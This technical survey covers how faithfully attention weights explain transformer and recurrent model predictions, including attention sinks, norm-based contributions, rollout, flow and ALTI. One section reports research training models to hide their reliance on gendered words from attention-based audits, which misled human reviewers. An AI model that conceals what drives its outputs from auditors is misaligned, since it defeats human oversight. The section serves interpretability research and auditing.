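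A model can rely on its attention weights even if a differently trained model could do without them. In *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) found that accuracy on IMDB fell by 0.8 percentage points when they trained a model with equal weights, and by 6.3 points when they imposed equal weights on a model that had learned its own. Training with equal weights therefore shows whether a task requires attention, but not whether a particular model uses it.

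Wiegreffe and Pinter next trained the same design eight times with different random starting values, to see how much attention weights vary without an adversary. On SST, a set of sentences from film reviews, the weights varied little. For patients without diabetes, they varied so much that Jain and Wallace's very different alternatives looked less remarkable. This weakens the evidence for deliberate manipulation, but it also means a heatmap for such a patient depends partly on the random starting values.

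They then used the weights to guide a simpler network that processed each word separately. If the weights mark informative words, they should help a network that cannot see the context. They also trained an adversary, a complete model that learned to imitate the original model's predictions while keeping its attention weights as different as possible. For each input, its training minimised

$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a,\hat y_b)-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a\,\|\,\alpha_b)$$

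Here $a$ is the adversary and $b$ the original, KL is another measure of the difference between two sets of weights, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly training rewards that difference. The table gives the simpler network's F1 scores with weights from each source:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
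| Original recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On every task, the simple network did better with the original model's weights than with equal weights or weights it learned for itself, so the original weights were not arbitrary. The adversary's weights did much worse than the originals on three tasks but just as well on Anemia, which asks whether a patient's anemia is chronic or acute. Wiegreffe and Pinter suggest that a few telling words made the original weights hard to replace on Anemia, and the adversary's weights did stay closer to the originals there than on the other tasks.

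The simple network's results show that the original weights pick out useful words, but not that they faithfully describe the recurrent model. Suppose the adversary's encoder moves the information from "waste" into the hidden state at "was" and the adversary then attends to "was". Its weights would correctly record which hidden state it used, but they would work poorly in a network that receives only the word "was". Poor scores in this test therefore do not show that the adversary's weights are unfaithful to the adversary.

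The adversary's results partly supported both sides. With $\lambda = 0.001$ on IMDb, its weights differed from the originals by 0.615 on average, close to the maximum of 0.69, while its F1 was about the same (0.905, compared with 0.902). On Diabetes, the same setting reduced F1 from 0.775 to 0.690. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that attention weights can be easy to manipulate, but that Jain and Wallace's search, which treated each input separately, had greatly exaggerated how easy.

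Two models can make nearly the same predictions with very different attention weights, so good predictions are not enough to justify reading a model's weights as facts about the data. This difference does not prove that the original weights are unfaithful.

### Training a model to hide what it uses

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, asked whether someone could train a model to conceal its reliance on particular words. This is the experiment on gendered words and user trust mentioned in the previous section. They added a penalty to the usual training objective:

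$$R=-\lambda\log\Big(1-\sum_{i\in I}\alpha_i\Big)$$

The set $I$ contains the words that the model should appear to ignore. The penalty is zero if these words receive no attention, and it grows without limit as their share of the attention weight approaches 1. For models with several heads, the penalty applies either to the average over heads or to the head that gives these words the most weight. The second option is meant for cases where an auditor might check the heads one by one.

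They chose tasks where the hidden words improve accuracy, so that a model could not match its original accuracy without using them. One task was to tell surgeons from other physicians by their biographies, in data where they had strengthened the link between gender and occupation. Another was to identify the gender of a person in a Wikipedia biography, with labels that depended only on pronouns. A third was to classify film reviews with an unrelated Wikipedia sentence attached, where the hidden words were the whole review. The models included BERT, a transformer with 12 layers of 12 heads. The table shows accuracy in percent and, in brackets, the share of attention on the hidden words, with $\lambda = 0.1$ for the penalised models:

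| Model and task | Trained without the words | Ordinary training | Trained with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, occupation | 93.3 | 96.4 (50.3%) | 96.4 (0.08%) |
| BERT, occupation | 95.0 | 97.2 (13.9%) | 97.2 (0.01%) |
| BERT, gender | 72.8 | 100 (80.8%) | 99.9 (under 0.001%) |
| No encoder, film reviews | 48.9 | 70.7 (48.4%) | 67.9 (36.4%) |

In the first three rows, the penalty removed nearly all the attention with little effect on accuracy. It worked less well on the model in the last row, which has no encoder. When Pruthi and colleagues raised $\lambda$ to 1, the share of that model's attention on the review fell to 8.7%, but its accuracy dropped to 48.4%, no better than guessing.

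Pruthi and colleagues found two ways in which information about the pronouns reached the prediction despite their small attention weights. In recurrent models, the encoder had already copied it into neighbouring hidden states. When they set the remaining weights on pronouns to exactly zero after training, the recurrent model still identified gender correctly more than 99% of the time. The model without an encoder could not copy information this way, and its accuracy fell to about 50%. It had instead learned longer vectors for the pronouns, so even a tiny weight could add substantially to the average.

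They saw similar shifts when they trained small models to copy or reorder sequences while penalizing attention to the correct input items. Some of the models attended one or two positions away from the correct item and still gave the right output. Koehn and Knowles had seen such a shift in a German-to-English system trained without this penalty.

In their study, three graduate students each judged 50 predictions from each of three recurrent models, each with about 96% accuracy on the occupation task. The students thought gender had influenced 66% of the predictions when the highlights showed ordinary attention, and 0% when they showed the penalised model's attention. They also rated how well the highlights captured what drove the predictions, on a scale from 1 to 4. Ordinary attention averaged 3.00 and the penalised model's averaged 2.67. A model trained with Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversarial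 objective also concealed the role of gender, but it scored 1.00 because it usually put all its attention on one uninformative word.

These experiments show that a word can influence a prediction even when it receives almost no attention, but they do not show that ordinary training hides influence in this way. The ordinary recurrent model put half its attention on gendered words, and people looking at its heatmaps usually noticed. An auditor relying on attention would therefore need to know how the model was trained, and a dishonest developer would hide that information.

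### How much the task matters

Pruthi and colleagues remarked that earlier studies of whether attention is interpretable covered only classification. Vashishth and colleagues argued that this restriction explained much of the disagreement. When a model classifies a single text, its attention score for a position depends only on the hidden state there, because the query is the same for every input. They compared this to a gate, which scales each input according to its own content. In inference, question answering and translation, the score also depends on other text, such as a question or the translation so far.

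They shuffled the weights of trained recurrent models, as Jain and Wallace had done, but measured how much accuracy or translation quality fell. The table shows the results for models with the original attention formula of Bahdanau and colleagues:

| Task | Original score | Change after shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| SST, one text | 83.4% | −1.7 |
| IMDB, one text | 90.7% | −5.1 |
| SNLI, two texts | 75.7% | −41.0 |
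| CNN, article and question | 63.4% | −54.8 |
| bAbI, one supporting fact | 96.1% | −67.8 |
| Multi30k, translation | 31.3 BLEU | −29.7 |

The model designs account for some of this large contrast. In the model for pairs of texts, the second text influences the classifier only through the weights on the first, so equal weights give the classifier no information about the second text. When Vashishth and colleagues trained the SNLI model with equal weights, its accuracy was 33.9%, about chance for three labels. The drop shows that accuracy depends on the weights as a whole, but not that a heavily weighted word caused a prediction.

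Their study with annotators is better evidence on that point. For each of two tasks, they showed people 100 examples with original weights and 100 with shuffled weights, and asked whether the three most heavily weighted words were relevant to the prediction. With shuffled weights, the words were irrelevant but the prediction was still correct in 74.5% of cases on IMDB and 14.5% on bAbI. Attending to irrelevant words usually didn't harm the film-review classifier's predictions, but it usually made the question-answering model fail.

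Vashishth and colleagues concluded that on tasks with more than one text, attention weights are interpretable and agree with measures of importance. They based the claim about importance on a removal test like Serrano and Smith's, in which removing the heaviest weight changed the output substantially more than removing a random one. Jain and Wallace's correlations do not show the same pattern, since they were about the same for SNLI as for IMDB and lower for question answering. The task clearly affects how much a model depends on its attention, but it is less clear that attention ranks all the words more accurately on tasks with more than one text.

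### From recurrent classifiers to transformers

The finding that shuffled weights often make little difference does not hold for transformers. When Vashishth and colleagues shuffled the weights in successive layers of BERT and of a translation transformer, performance fell substantially on all three kinds of task, including classification of a single text. They attribute this to self-attention, in which a token's score also depends on the token reading it, so attention does not act as a simple gate. In the translation model, performance fell most when they shuffled the weights in the first decoder layer or those linking the decoder to the encoder, which largely cut the decoder off from the source sentence.

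The warning against using raw weights to rank words also applies to transformers. It came from models whose encoders mixed information between words, as transformers do. Neely and colleagues' results for DistilBERT are weak evidence, because their comparison methods disagreed so much. *Contribution Weights* (2026) provides better evidence by removing tokens from the input of language models. In every model and data set it tested, a measure that also accounts for the vectors being averaged was better than raw attention weights at predicting which tokens mattered.

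Pruthi and colleagues showed directly that a transformer can be trained to rely on certain words while giving them little attention, but under restricted conditions. They blocked attention between those words and the rest of the text in every layer, so that only BERT's classification token could attend to both, and they penalised that token's attention to those words. An unrestricted transformer would have more routes for passing on information from them, so its reliance on the words should be easier to conceal.

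Jain and Wallace's adversarial weights and Wiegreffe and Pinter's trained adversary have less clear implications for language models, because both concerned a single set of attention weights in models that mostly chose between two answers. A language model chooses each token from a large vocabulary, which leaves less room for different weights to produce the same output. But it also has many heads that may compensate for one another, as the name-mover experiments showed. Wiegreffe and Pinter left other tasks for future work, and Serrano and Smith warned that self-attention and lower layers might behave differently.

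*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) found no definitive theoretical support for either side, and Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, described the debate as still open. Some researchers have since tried to change what the weights mean, for instance by training recurrent models to keep their hidden states distinct. Others have tested the weights by intervention. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) changes where text-generating models attend and checks whether their behaviour changes as predicted.

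## Why a large weight can carry little information

An edge's contribution is its weight times the transformed value $W_O v_j$. To see the effect in the three-position example, suppose that the transformed values at positions 1, 2 and 3 are the single numbers 0.1, 2.0 and 1.0:

| Edge | Weight | Transformed value | Contribution | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 → 3 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 12% |
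| 2 → 3 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.40 | 70% |
| 3 → 3 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 18% |

The head adds 0.57 to position 3. Most of that comes from position 2, although a heatmap of the weights suggests that most of it comes from position 1.

### Measuring contributions by their length

In a real model the contributions are vectors, so a map needs some way to turn each one into a number. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, used the vector's length, or norm:

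$$\lVert A_{ij}\,W_O v_j\rVert = A_{ij}\,\lVert W_O v_j\rVert$$

The heads of a layer can be combined by adding the vectors they send from $j$ to $i$ and then measuring the length of the sum. Contributions that point in opposite directions therefore cancel, as they do in the model.

This norm-based analysis was applied to BERT on 992 passages from Wikipedia. In an average head, the standard deviation of the transformed value vectors' lengths was 22% of their mean. In the most uneven head, the lengths ranged from 0.96 to 12.66, so two edges with the same weight could contribute vectors whose lengths differed more than tenfold.

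The maps changed most for the separator token, which BERT's input format places after each passage. Many heads give it very large weights. Clark and colleagues suggested in 2019 that a head attends to the separator when the other tokens hold nothing useful for it. The lengths support this idea, because large weights on separators tended to fall on short vectors. The rank correlation between weight and transformed-value length was −0.69 for separators, −0.25 for periods and commas, and only −0.06 for ordinary words. BERT also gave common words shorter vectors than rare ones, but the weights showed almost no relation to word frequency, so a heatmap of weights does not show this discounting of common words.

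For translation, Kobayashi and colleagues compared both kinds of map with word alignments made by people. They trained German-to-English transformers and matched each English word with the German word that had the largest weight or the largest norm. When they matched the German word to the English word that the decoder had just received as input, using norms instead of weights lowered the alignment error rate in the best layer from 29.8% to 25.0%. When they matched it to the word that the decoder was about to output, the error rates were 47.7% with weights and 41.4% with norms. Choosing the right English word therefore reduced errors more than replacing weights with norms.

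Correcting for value length can make little difference. Manvi and Tajreen (2026), in *Attention as a Routing Graph*, picked out small sets of edges in GPT-2 and Pythia models and checked that removing them hurt the prediction. Ranking edges by weight times value length worked only slightly better than ranking them by weight alone. This may be because they had already excluded edges from the first token, where large weights and short values often occur together.

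### Adding the rest of the layer

A map of contributions still leaves out the residual connection and layer normalisation. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2021) adds both. Normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation and multiplies each entry by a learned number. For a given input, the standard deviation is a known number, so the output splits exactly into one part per input position.

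They then measured how much of each new vector came from other positions:

$$r_i=\frac{\lVert \text{part from other positions}\rVert}{\lVert \text{part from other positions}\rVert+\lVert \text{part from position } i\rVert}$$

The table shows the average of this ratio for BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model:

| What the map includes | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Contributions | 85.2% | 84.4% |
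| Weights, assuming the residual connection counts for half | 48.6% | 47.9% |
| Contributions and residual connection | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| Contributions, residual connection and normalisation | 18.8% | 16.2% |

With everything included, the maps were almost diagonal, meaning that each position mostly kept its own information. Abnar and Zuidema's half-and-half assumption, used in the third row, clearly overstates the mixing in these models. Kobayashi and colleagues think the low ratios help explain why other researchers could discard learned attention patterns with little loss of performance.

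Attention can matter even when the ratio is low, because a short vector can still change a prediction. BERT's training also favours preservation, since most of the input words are intact and the model only has to reproduce them. For masked words, which the model has to predict from context, the middle and later layers mixed in more information from other positions.

The feed-forward network, which comes next, processes each position separately, so it creates no new edges. But the vector it receives already mixes contributions from several positions, and it can amplify some more than others. Its nonlinear step also makes these contributions harder to separate. For example, a unit might leave positive inputs unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. If one position supplies 3 and another −2, the unit outputs 1, but processing the two separately would give 3 and 0, which add up to 3. In *Analyzing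 Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023) used Integrated Gradients to divide the output of this step among the positions so that the shares add up to that output.

The feed-forward networks changed the maps, strengthening links between pieces of the same word and between words that form a name or fixed phrase. However, later steps undid much of this. In most layers, the vector arriving through the residual connection was more than twice as long as the feed-forward output, and normalisation shrank the few entries where that output was extreme. A map that omits the feed-forward network is therefore less misleading than the network's size suggests, at least for BERT and the small GPT-2 and OPT models that Kobayashi and colleagues tested.

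### Attention sinks

In language models, the first few tokens play a role like that of BERT's separator. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) reports this effect in work on running models on endless text. A model normally stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens, and an obvious way to save memory is to keep only the most recent ones. With only the last 1,024 tokens kept, Llama-2-13B had a perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, of 5,158. Keeping the first four tokens and the last 1,020 reduced it to 5.40. Perplexity was still only 5.60 when line breaks replaced those first four tokens, so their content hardly mattered.

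Xiao and colleagues called tokens that receive large weights but carry little information attention sinks, and traced them to softmax. A head's weights must add up to one even if no token is relevant, so the surplus weight has to go somewhere. The first token is a convenient place because every later position can attend to it.

The example shows why dropping a sink is so harmful. Without position 1, the weights on positions 2 and 3 grow to 0.67 and 0.33, and the head's output rises from 0.57 to 1.67. Position 1 adds almost nothing to the output directly, but its large weight keeps the other weights small.

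In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) found that the first token's key and value vectors in LLaMA3-8B were much shorter than those of other tokens. Its key still got high scores because it pointed in nearly the same direction as the other positions' queries. The first token received an average weight above 0.3, their threshold for a sink, in 99% of heads on ordinary text and 91% on random tokens. A bright first column in a heatmap therefore indicates very little about the sentence.

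Sinks result from training. In a small model that Gu and colleagues trained, they appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000. When the first two tokens of every training passage were random, the sink mostly moved to the second token. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) describes a possible feedback loop in which heavy attention to a token leads training to shrink its value vector, which makes the token a better place for surplus attention.

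*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that softmax attention needs a sink to do some tasks. In the task it analyzes, a head must output the average of the preceding tokens, excluding the start token, at a position marked by a trigger, and zero at every other position. If the head spread its weight over ordinary tokens at a position without the trigger, it could output zero only by making their transformed values nearly zero, which would leave it nothing to average at the trigger. Any single-layer model that does the task almost perfectly must therefore use the start token as a sink, putting nearly all its weight there wherever the trigger is absent. For deeper models, the theorem guarantees only that a sink appears in some layer at some position.

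The task is artificial, but some heads in real models behave similarly. Ran-Milo cites a head in Gemma 7B that becomes active at apostrophes and otherwise attends to the start token. The proof does not explain every sink. *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (2026) offers a compatible explanation, arguing that training with softmax can by itself drive attention towards a single token.

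### What happens when the sink is removed

If heads need somewhere to put surplus weight, a designer can supply it. One proposal adds 1 to the denominator of softmax:

$$A_{ij}=\frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{1+\sum_m \exp(s_{im})}$$

This is equivalent to adding a token whose key and value are both zero. Xiao and colleagues found that a small model trained this way still relied on the first few tokens of a passage, but a model trained with a learned sink token at the start of every passage needed only that token.

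Gu and colleagues gave each head an extra learnable key with a value fixed at zero. The sink moved from the first token to this key in 73% of heads, and the model predicted text as well as before. When they fixed the extra value at a long vector instead, the sink largely returned to the first token. A sink requires a key that attracts weight and a value that adds almost nothing to the head's output. With the extra key present, the weights on the real tokens add up to less than one, and the difference is the head's surplus weight.

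Dropping the requirement that attention weights add up to one can also prevent sinks. In a model with a billion parameters, this cut the share of heads with a sink from 45% to 2.5%, but predictions were slightly worse. Other replacements for softmax have worked less well in larger models. *Underscoring the Problem* (2026) reports that a sink-free function called Softpick nearly matches softmax in small models but falls behind in larger ones.

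Gating keeps softmax and adds a way to turn a head down. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiplied each head's output by numbers between 0 and 1, which the model computes from the vector at the reading position:

$$\text{output}_i = W_O\Big(\sigma(W_g x_i)\odot \sum_j A_{ij}v_j\Big)$$

Here $W_g$ is a learned matrix, $\sigma$ squeezes each number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. They trained versions of a 15-billion-parameter model with different gates. The table also gives the size of the largest entries in the residual stream, because extreme entries often accompany sinks:

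| Gate | Average weight on the first token | Largest entries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 1,053 |
| On the head's output, separate for each entry | 4.8% | 94 |
| On the head's output, one number per head | 7.3% | 98 |
| On the head's output, shared by all heads | 30.1% | 286 |
| On the values, before averaging | 29.7% | 125 |
| On the head's output, the same for every input | 36.4% | 471 |
| On the head's output, never below 0.5 | 45.1% | 892 |

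The sink nearly vanished only when each head had its own gate that depended on the reading position and could close almost completely. A gate on the values removed most of the extreme entries but left a substantial sink, so sinks do not require those entries.

The best gate also improved the model's predictions. On a long-context benchmark, gated and ordinary models scored about the same at 32,000 tokens. After Qiu and colleagues extended the models to 128,000 tokens, the gated one scored 58.8 and the ordinary one 31.7. They suspect that sinks adapt badly to the extension method, but they say they have no rigorous explanation. According to *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026), the gate also weakens the gradients that pass through the values at sink positions during training.

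Heatmaps from a gated model should contain fewer misleading columns, but they leave out the gate. As *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026) notes, the gate acts after softmax, so the weights still add up to one when the head is almost off. In the example, a gate of 0.1 would cut the output from 0.57 to 0.057 without changing any weight. A contribution map for such a model has to include the gate.

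A harmful input can also do its damage in layers other than those where it draws the most attention. In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) trained a single input vector to make a language model reproduce a long passage. The vector drew 20–60% of the attention in middle layers and made the model worse at other tasks. Blocking attention to it in early layers restored the model's abilities, but blocking it in the later layers where it drew the most attention had little effect.

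### When different weights give the same output

Different weights can give the same output, as with the earlier classifier that averages three words. In the three-position example, weights of 0.5, 0.02 and 0.48 also give an output of 0.57, even though the edge from position 2 has almost no weight.

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, proved that such alternatives generally exist once a sequence is long enough. Let $T$ be the matrix whose rows are the transformed values $W_O v_j$, so that $AT$ is the head's output. $T$ has one row per position, but at most $d_v$ of its rows can be independent, where $d_v$ is the length of a value vector. With more than $d_v$ positions, there are nonzero changes $\tilde A$ for which

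$$\tilde A T = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad (A+\tilde A)\,T = A\,T$$

Such changes form the null space of $T$. One more position guarantees that some of them also keep each row's sum at one. Softmax weights are all positive, so a small enough change keeps them positive. BERT's value vectors have 64 entries, so the guarantee starts at 66 tokens. For a time-series model whose value vectors have 16 entries, it starts at 18 time steps.

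This goes further than Jain and Wallace's search for alternative weights, which allowed small changes in the prediction. Here the head's output is identical, and so is everything the model computes from it.

Brunner and colleagues proposed removing the part of the weights that has no effect. Effective attention is what remains after subtracting the projection of $A$ onto the null space:

$$A^{\perp} = A - \mathrm{Proj}_{\mathrm{null}(T)}(A)$$

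In the example, the effective weights are about 0.01, 0.23 and 0.11. They still produce 0.57, but they no longer add up to one, and in other cases some can be negative. Every set of weights that gives 0.57 has the same effective weights, so they describe the output rather than the particular weights the head used. They also don't measure how much each position contributed. Position 2 contributed 0.40, but multiplying its effective weight of 0.23 by its value of 2.0 gives about 0.46.

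On BERT, effective and ordinary attention were identical for inputs shorter than 64 tokens and diverged as inputs grew towards 128. Ordinary attention peaked at the separator in the middle layers and at punctuation in the last layers, but effective attention had neither peak. Norm-based analysis, a different correction, also showed that separators contributed little. Kobayashi and colleagues object that effective attention depends on input length and only removes weight that cancels out, without accounting for the size of the remaining vectors.

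These alternatives, like Jain and Wallace's, do not cast doubt on which weights the model computed. The proof matters more when someone compares two heatmaps of long inputs and assumes that every visible difference affected the output. Effective attention is useful for checking that assumption.

Some later work narrows the set of alternative weights. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) allows only weights that the head's own queries and keys can produce, a condition absent from Brunner and colleagues' proof. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) changes the projection so that the corrected weights still add up to one. Brunner and colleagues had considered this constraint but found the result hard to interpret, because it no longer cleanly separates the part that affects the output from the part that does not.

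### The missing sign

Weights also have no sign, which put them at a disadvantage to gradients in Serrano and Smith's removal tests. If the value at position 2 were −2.0, its edge would contribute −0.40 and the head's total would be −0.23, but the weights would be the same. Norms have the same limitation, since the length of the contribution would still be 0.40.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how often this misleads people who read weights as support for a prediction. Their test removes the input item with the largest explanation score, ignoring the score's sign, and measures the change in the model's confidence in its original answer, much as occlusion does. If the score was positive but confidence rose after the removal, the item had been working against the answer, and the explanation fails for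 that input. A negative score fails if confidence falls. The table shows the failure rates for four kinds of score on restaurant and business reviews, news topics and questions about images. The gradients are those of the prediction with respect to the attention weights:

| Score | Yelp reviews | AG News | VQA 2.0 (images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 31% | 28% | 40% |
| Weight × size of gradient | 15% | 7% | 25% |
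| Weight × sign of gradient | 16% | 18% | 27% |
| Weight × gradient | 2% | 3% | 6% |

In 28–40% of cases, the most heavily weighted item reduced the model's confidence in its answer. In one review that a model classified as negative, raw attention gave positive scores to both "horrible garbage" and "good service", although the second phrase counted against the prediction.

The scores in the second row can never be negative, yet they failed much less often than raw weights, so the sign was not the only problem. Multiplying by the size of the gradient must have changed which item ranked first, often to one that supported the answer. Scores based on norms did about as badly as raw weights in the tests overall.

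The success of weight × gradient makes sense in terms of contributions. Let $p$ be the score of the predicted answer and $g_i$ its gradient with respect to the head's output at position $i$. Then

$$A_{ij}\,\frac{\partial p}{\partial A_{ij}} = \big(A_{ij}\,W_O v_j\big)\cdot g_i$$

The right-hand side is the edge's contribution along the direction that raises the score. It is positive if the edge pushes towards the answer and negative if it pushes away. This measure includes the value and the sign, which a raw weight lacks.

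The test checks only the top-ranked item, so an explanation can pass even if its other scores are wrong. Removing an item can also produce an unnatural input, and Liu and colleagues averaged over three ways of removing items to reduce this problem. A gradient describes the effect of a very small change, which may differ from the effect of removing the item. When Liu and colleagues added more nonlinear layers to their text classifiers, almost every method failed more often, including those that use gradients.

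## Combining edges across layers

Above the first layer of a transformer, every attention edge starts at a vector that already holds content from other positions, so labeling the edge with the word at its starting position can be misleading.

Brunner and colleagues measured this mixing in BERT. For the vector $e_i^{\,l}$ at position $i$ after layer $l$, they calculated how sensitive it was to each input token $x_j$, as a share of the total:

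$$c_{ij}^{\,l}=\frac{\lVert \partial e_i^{\,l}/\partial x_j\rVert}{\sum_k \lVert \partial e_i^{\,l}/\partial x_k\rVert}$$

The experiment used 408 inputs with an average of 58 tokens. The token at a vector's own position contributed a median of 30.6% of that vector after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the twelfth. It usually remained the largest contributor, but in the last two layers another token contributed more in 30% of cases. Nearby tokens contributed much of the rest, and distant tokens contributed more in deeper layers.

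Brunner and colleagues could still recover the original word 93% of the time by training a linear map from last-layer vectors back to input vectors and picking the closest token in the same input. A word can therefore be recovered from a vector that depends mostly on other words.

These shares seem to conflict with Kobayashi and colleagues' finding that only about 19% of a position's new vector in an average BERT layer comes from other positions. But Brunner and colleagues sum the lengths of dozens of separate gradients, including influences that may cancel, while Kobayashi and colleagues measure the length of the combined vector. Gradients also measure how sensitive a vector is to each input, not how much of the vector comes from that input. Even 19% per layer implies heavy mixing over a whole model, since keeping 81% in each of twelve layers would leave only about 8%.

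### Rollout and flow

To trace a later vector back to the input tokens, one has to combine the edges of several layers. Abnar and Zuidema proposed two ways to do this, attention rollout and attention flow. Both start by averaging the heads of each layer and adding the residual connection, which they assume counts as much as attention:

$$\hat A^{l} = 0.5\,A^{l} + 0.5\,I$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, which links each position only to itself. Rollout treats each entry of $\hat A^l$ as the proportion of a vector that came from each position in the layer below. Along a path these proportions multiply, and different paths between the same two points add up. Matrix multiplication does both at once:

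$$R = \hat A^{L}\,\hat A^{L-1}\cdots \hat A^{1}$$

In the three-position example, averaging with the identity changes position 3's weights from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.35, 0.1 and 0.55. Position 2's weights become 0.3 and 0.7, and position 1 keeps its weight of 1. Suppose the model has two layers with identical weights. Content from input 1 can reach position 3 along three paths:

- It stays at position 1 in the first layer, and position 3 reads it in the second: $1 \times 0.35 = 0.35$.
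- It moves to position 2 in the first layer and to position 3 in the second: $0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.03$.
- It moves to position 3 in the first layer and stays there: $0.35 \times 0.55 = 0.1925$.

The total is 0.5725. The same calculation gives 0.125 for input 2 and 0.3025 for input 3, and the three shares add up to 1.

Attention flow treats the same numbers as capacities, like the widths of pipes, and finds the maximum flow between position 3 and each input. *Attention Flows for General Transformers* (2022) gives the formal conditions that no edge may carry more than its capacity and that whatever enters an intermediate node must leave it. A single path can carry only as much as its narrowest edge. For input 1, the three paths can carry 0.35, 0.1 and 0.35, or 0.8 in total. The flows for inputs 2 and 3 are 0.2 and 0.55. The three flows do not add up to 1, because the method calculates each one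 as if the others did not use the same edges. In deeper models, paths to one input can also share an edge, so finding the maximum requires an algorithm, whose running time grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens. *Generalized Attention Flow* (2025) also builds on maximum flow.

Abnar and Zuidema tested both methods on a six-layer transformer that they had trained to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each input token in turn with a marker for an unknown word, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer changed. The table shows how well each method's ranking matched these changes, as an average rank correlation over 2,000 sentences:

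| Method | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw weights | 0.69 | −0.11 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Raw weights from the upper layers were nearly useless for ranking input words, while both methods of tracing them back, rollout and flow, worked well. The improvement was much smaller on DistilBERT, a pretrained model tested on film reviews. That test compared the rankings with gradients instead, and the last-layer correlations were 0.09 for raw weights, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow.

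Both methods also wrongly treat a weight as an amount of content. In the example, the transformed values were 0.1, 2.0 and 1.0, so position 1 supplied only 12% of what the head added to position 3. If we replace each layer's weights with shares of the contribution, using the same transformed values in both layers, rollout gives shares of 0.11, 0.54 and 0.35, and input 1 falls from first place to last. In a real model, an attention sink can have the same effect in every layer.

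A causal mask makes this worse. Position 1 can attend only to itself, so rollout attributes it entirely to input 1, while every later position receives some of position 1's content in each layer. With twelve copies of the example layer, rollout attributes 99% of position 3 to input 1. Abnar and Zuidema warned of this bias towards early tokens and recommended correcting for the number of positions each token can attend to.

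### Better scores for each edge

Rollout's matrix multiplication works with any non-negative score for the edges, so several later methods keep it and replace the weights.

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021) brought in gradients, first in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* and then, in a simpler form, in *Generic Attention-model Explainability*. The simpler version multiplies each weight by the gradient of the chosen answer's score $p$, sets negative results to zero and averages over heads:

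$$\bar A^{l}=\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h}\Big(A^{l,h}\odot\frac{\partial p}{\partial A^{l,h}}\Big)^{+},\qquad R \leftarrow R+\bar A^{l}R$$

Here $H$ is the number of heads, and $R$ starts as the identity matrix. As the previous section showed, weight times gradient equals the edge's contribution in the direction that raises the score. The method therefore accounts for the value vectors, and it can explain one answer rather than another. But it drops every edge that counts against the answer, and it fixes the strength of the residual connection at 1 instead of measuring it. The combined scores are also not amounts, because each gradient already covers everything between its layer and the output, so multiplying the layers together counts the effect of the later ones more than once.

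Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, used no gradients. Their method, ALTI, starts from the split by Kobayashi and colleagues, in which the output $y_i$ of the attention step is a sum of one vector $T_{ij}$ per input position. These vectors include the residual connection and the first normalisation. ALTI scores each one by how close it lies to the sum:

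$$c_{ij}=\frac{\max\big(0,\ \lVert y_i\rVert_1-\lVert y_i-T_{ij}\rVert_1\big)}{\sum_k \max\big(0,\ \lVert y_i\rVert_1-\lVert y_i-T_{ik}\rVert_1\big)}$$

The norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. Ferrando and colleagues preferred it to the usual Euclidean norm because a few entries in these models are extremely large and would dominate the result when squared.

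If all the contributions are positive numbers, as in the example, the formula returns their shares of the total. When contributions conflict, it differs from a norm by removing edges that work against the result from the map. If one position supplies 4 and another −1, the sum is 3. Norms would give shares of 80% and 20%, but ALTI gives 100% and 0%, because −1 is farther from 3 than zero is.

To test ALTI, Ferrando and colleagues removed the top-ranked 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens and averaged the fall in the probability of BERT's original answer. Larger falls are better:

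| Method | SST-2 (film reviews) | IMDB (film reviews) | Verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout of raw weights | 0.074 | 0.090 | 0.108 |
| Rollout of norms | 0.134 | 0.148 | 0.273 |
| Integrated Gradients (length) | 0.223 | 0.214 | 0.315 |
| ALTI | 0.317 | 0.308 | 0.372 |

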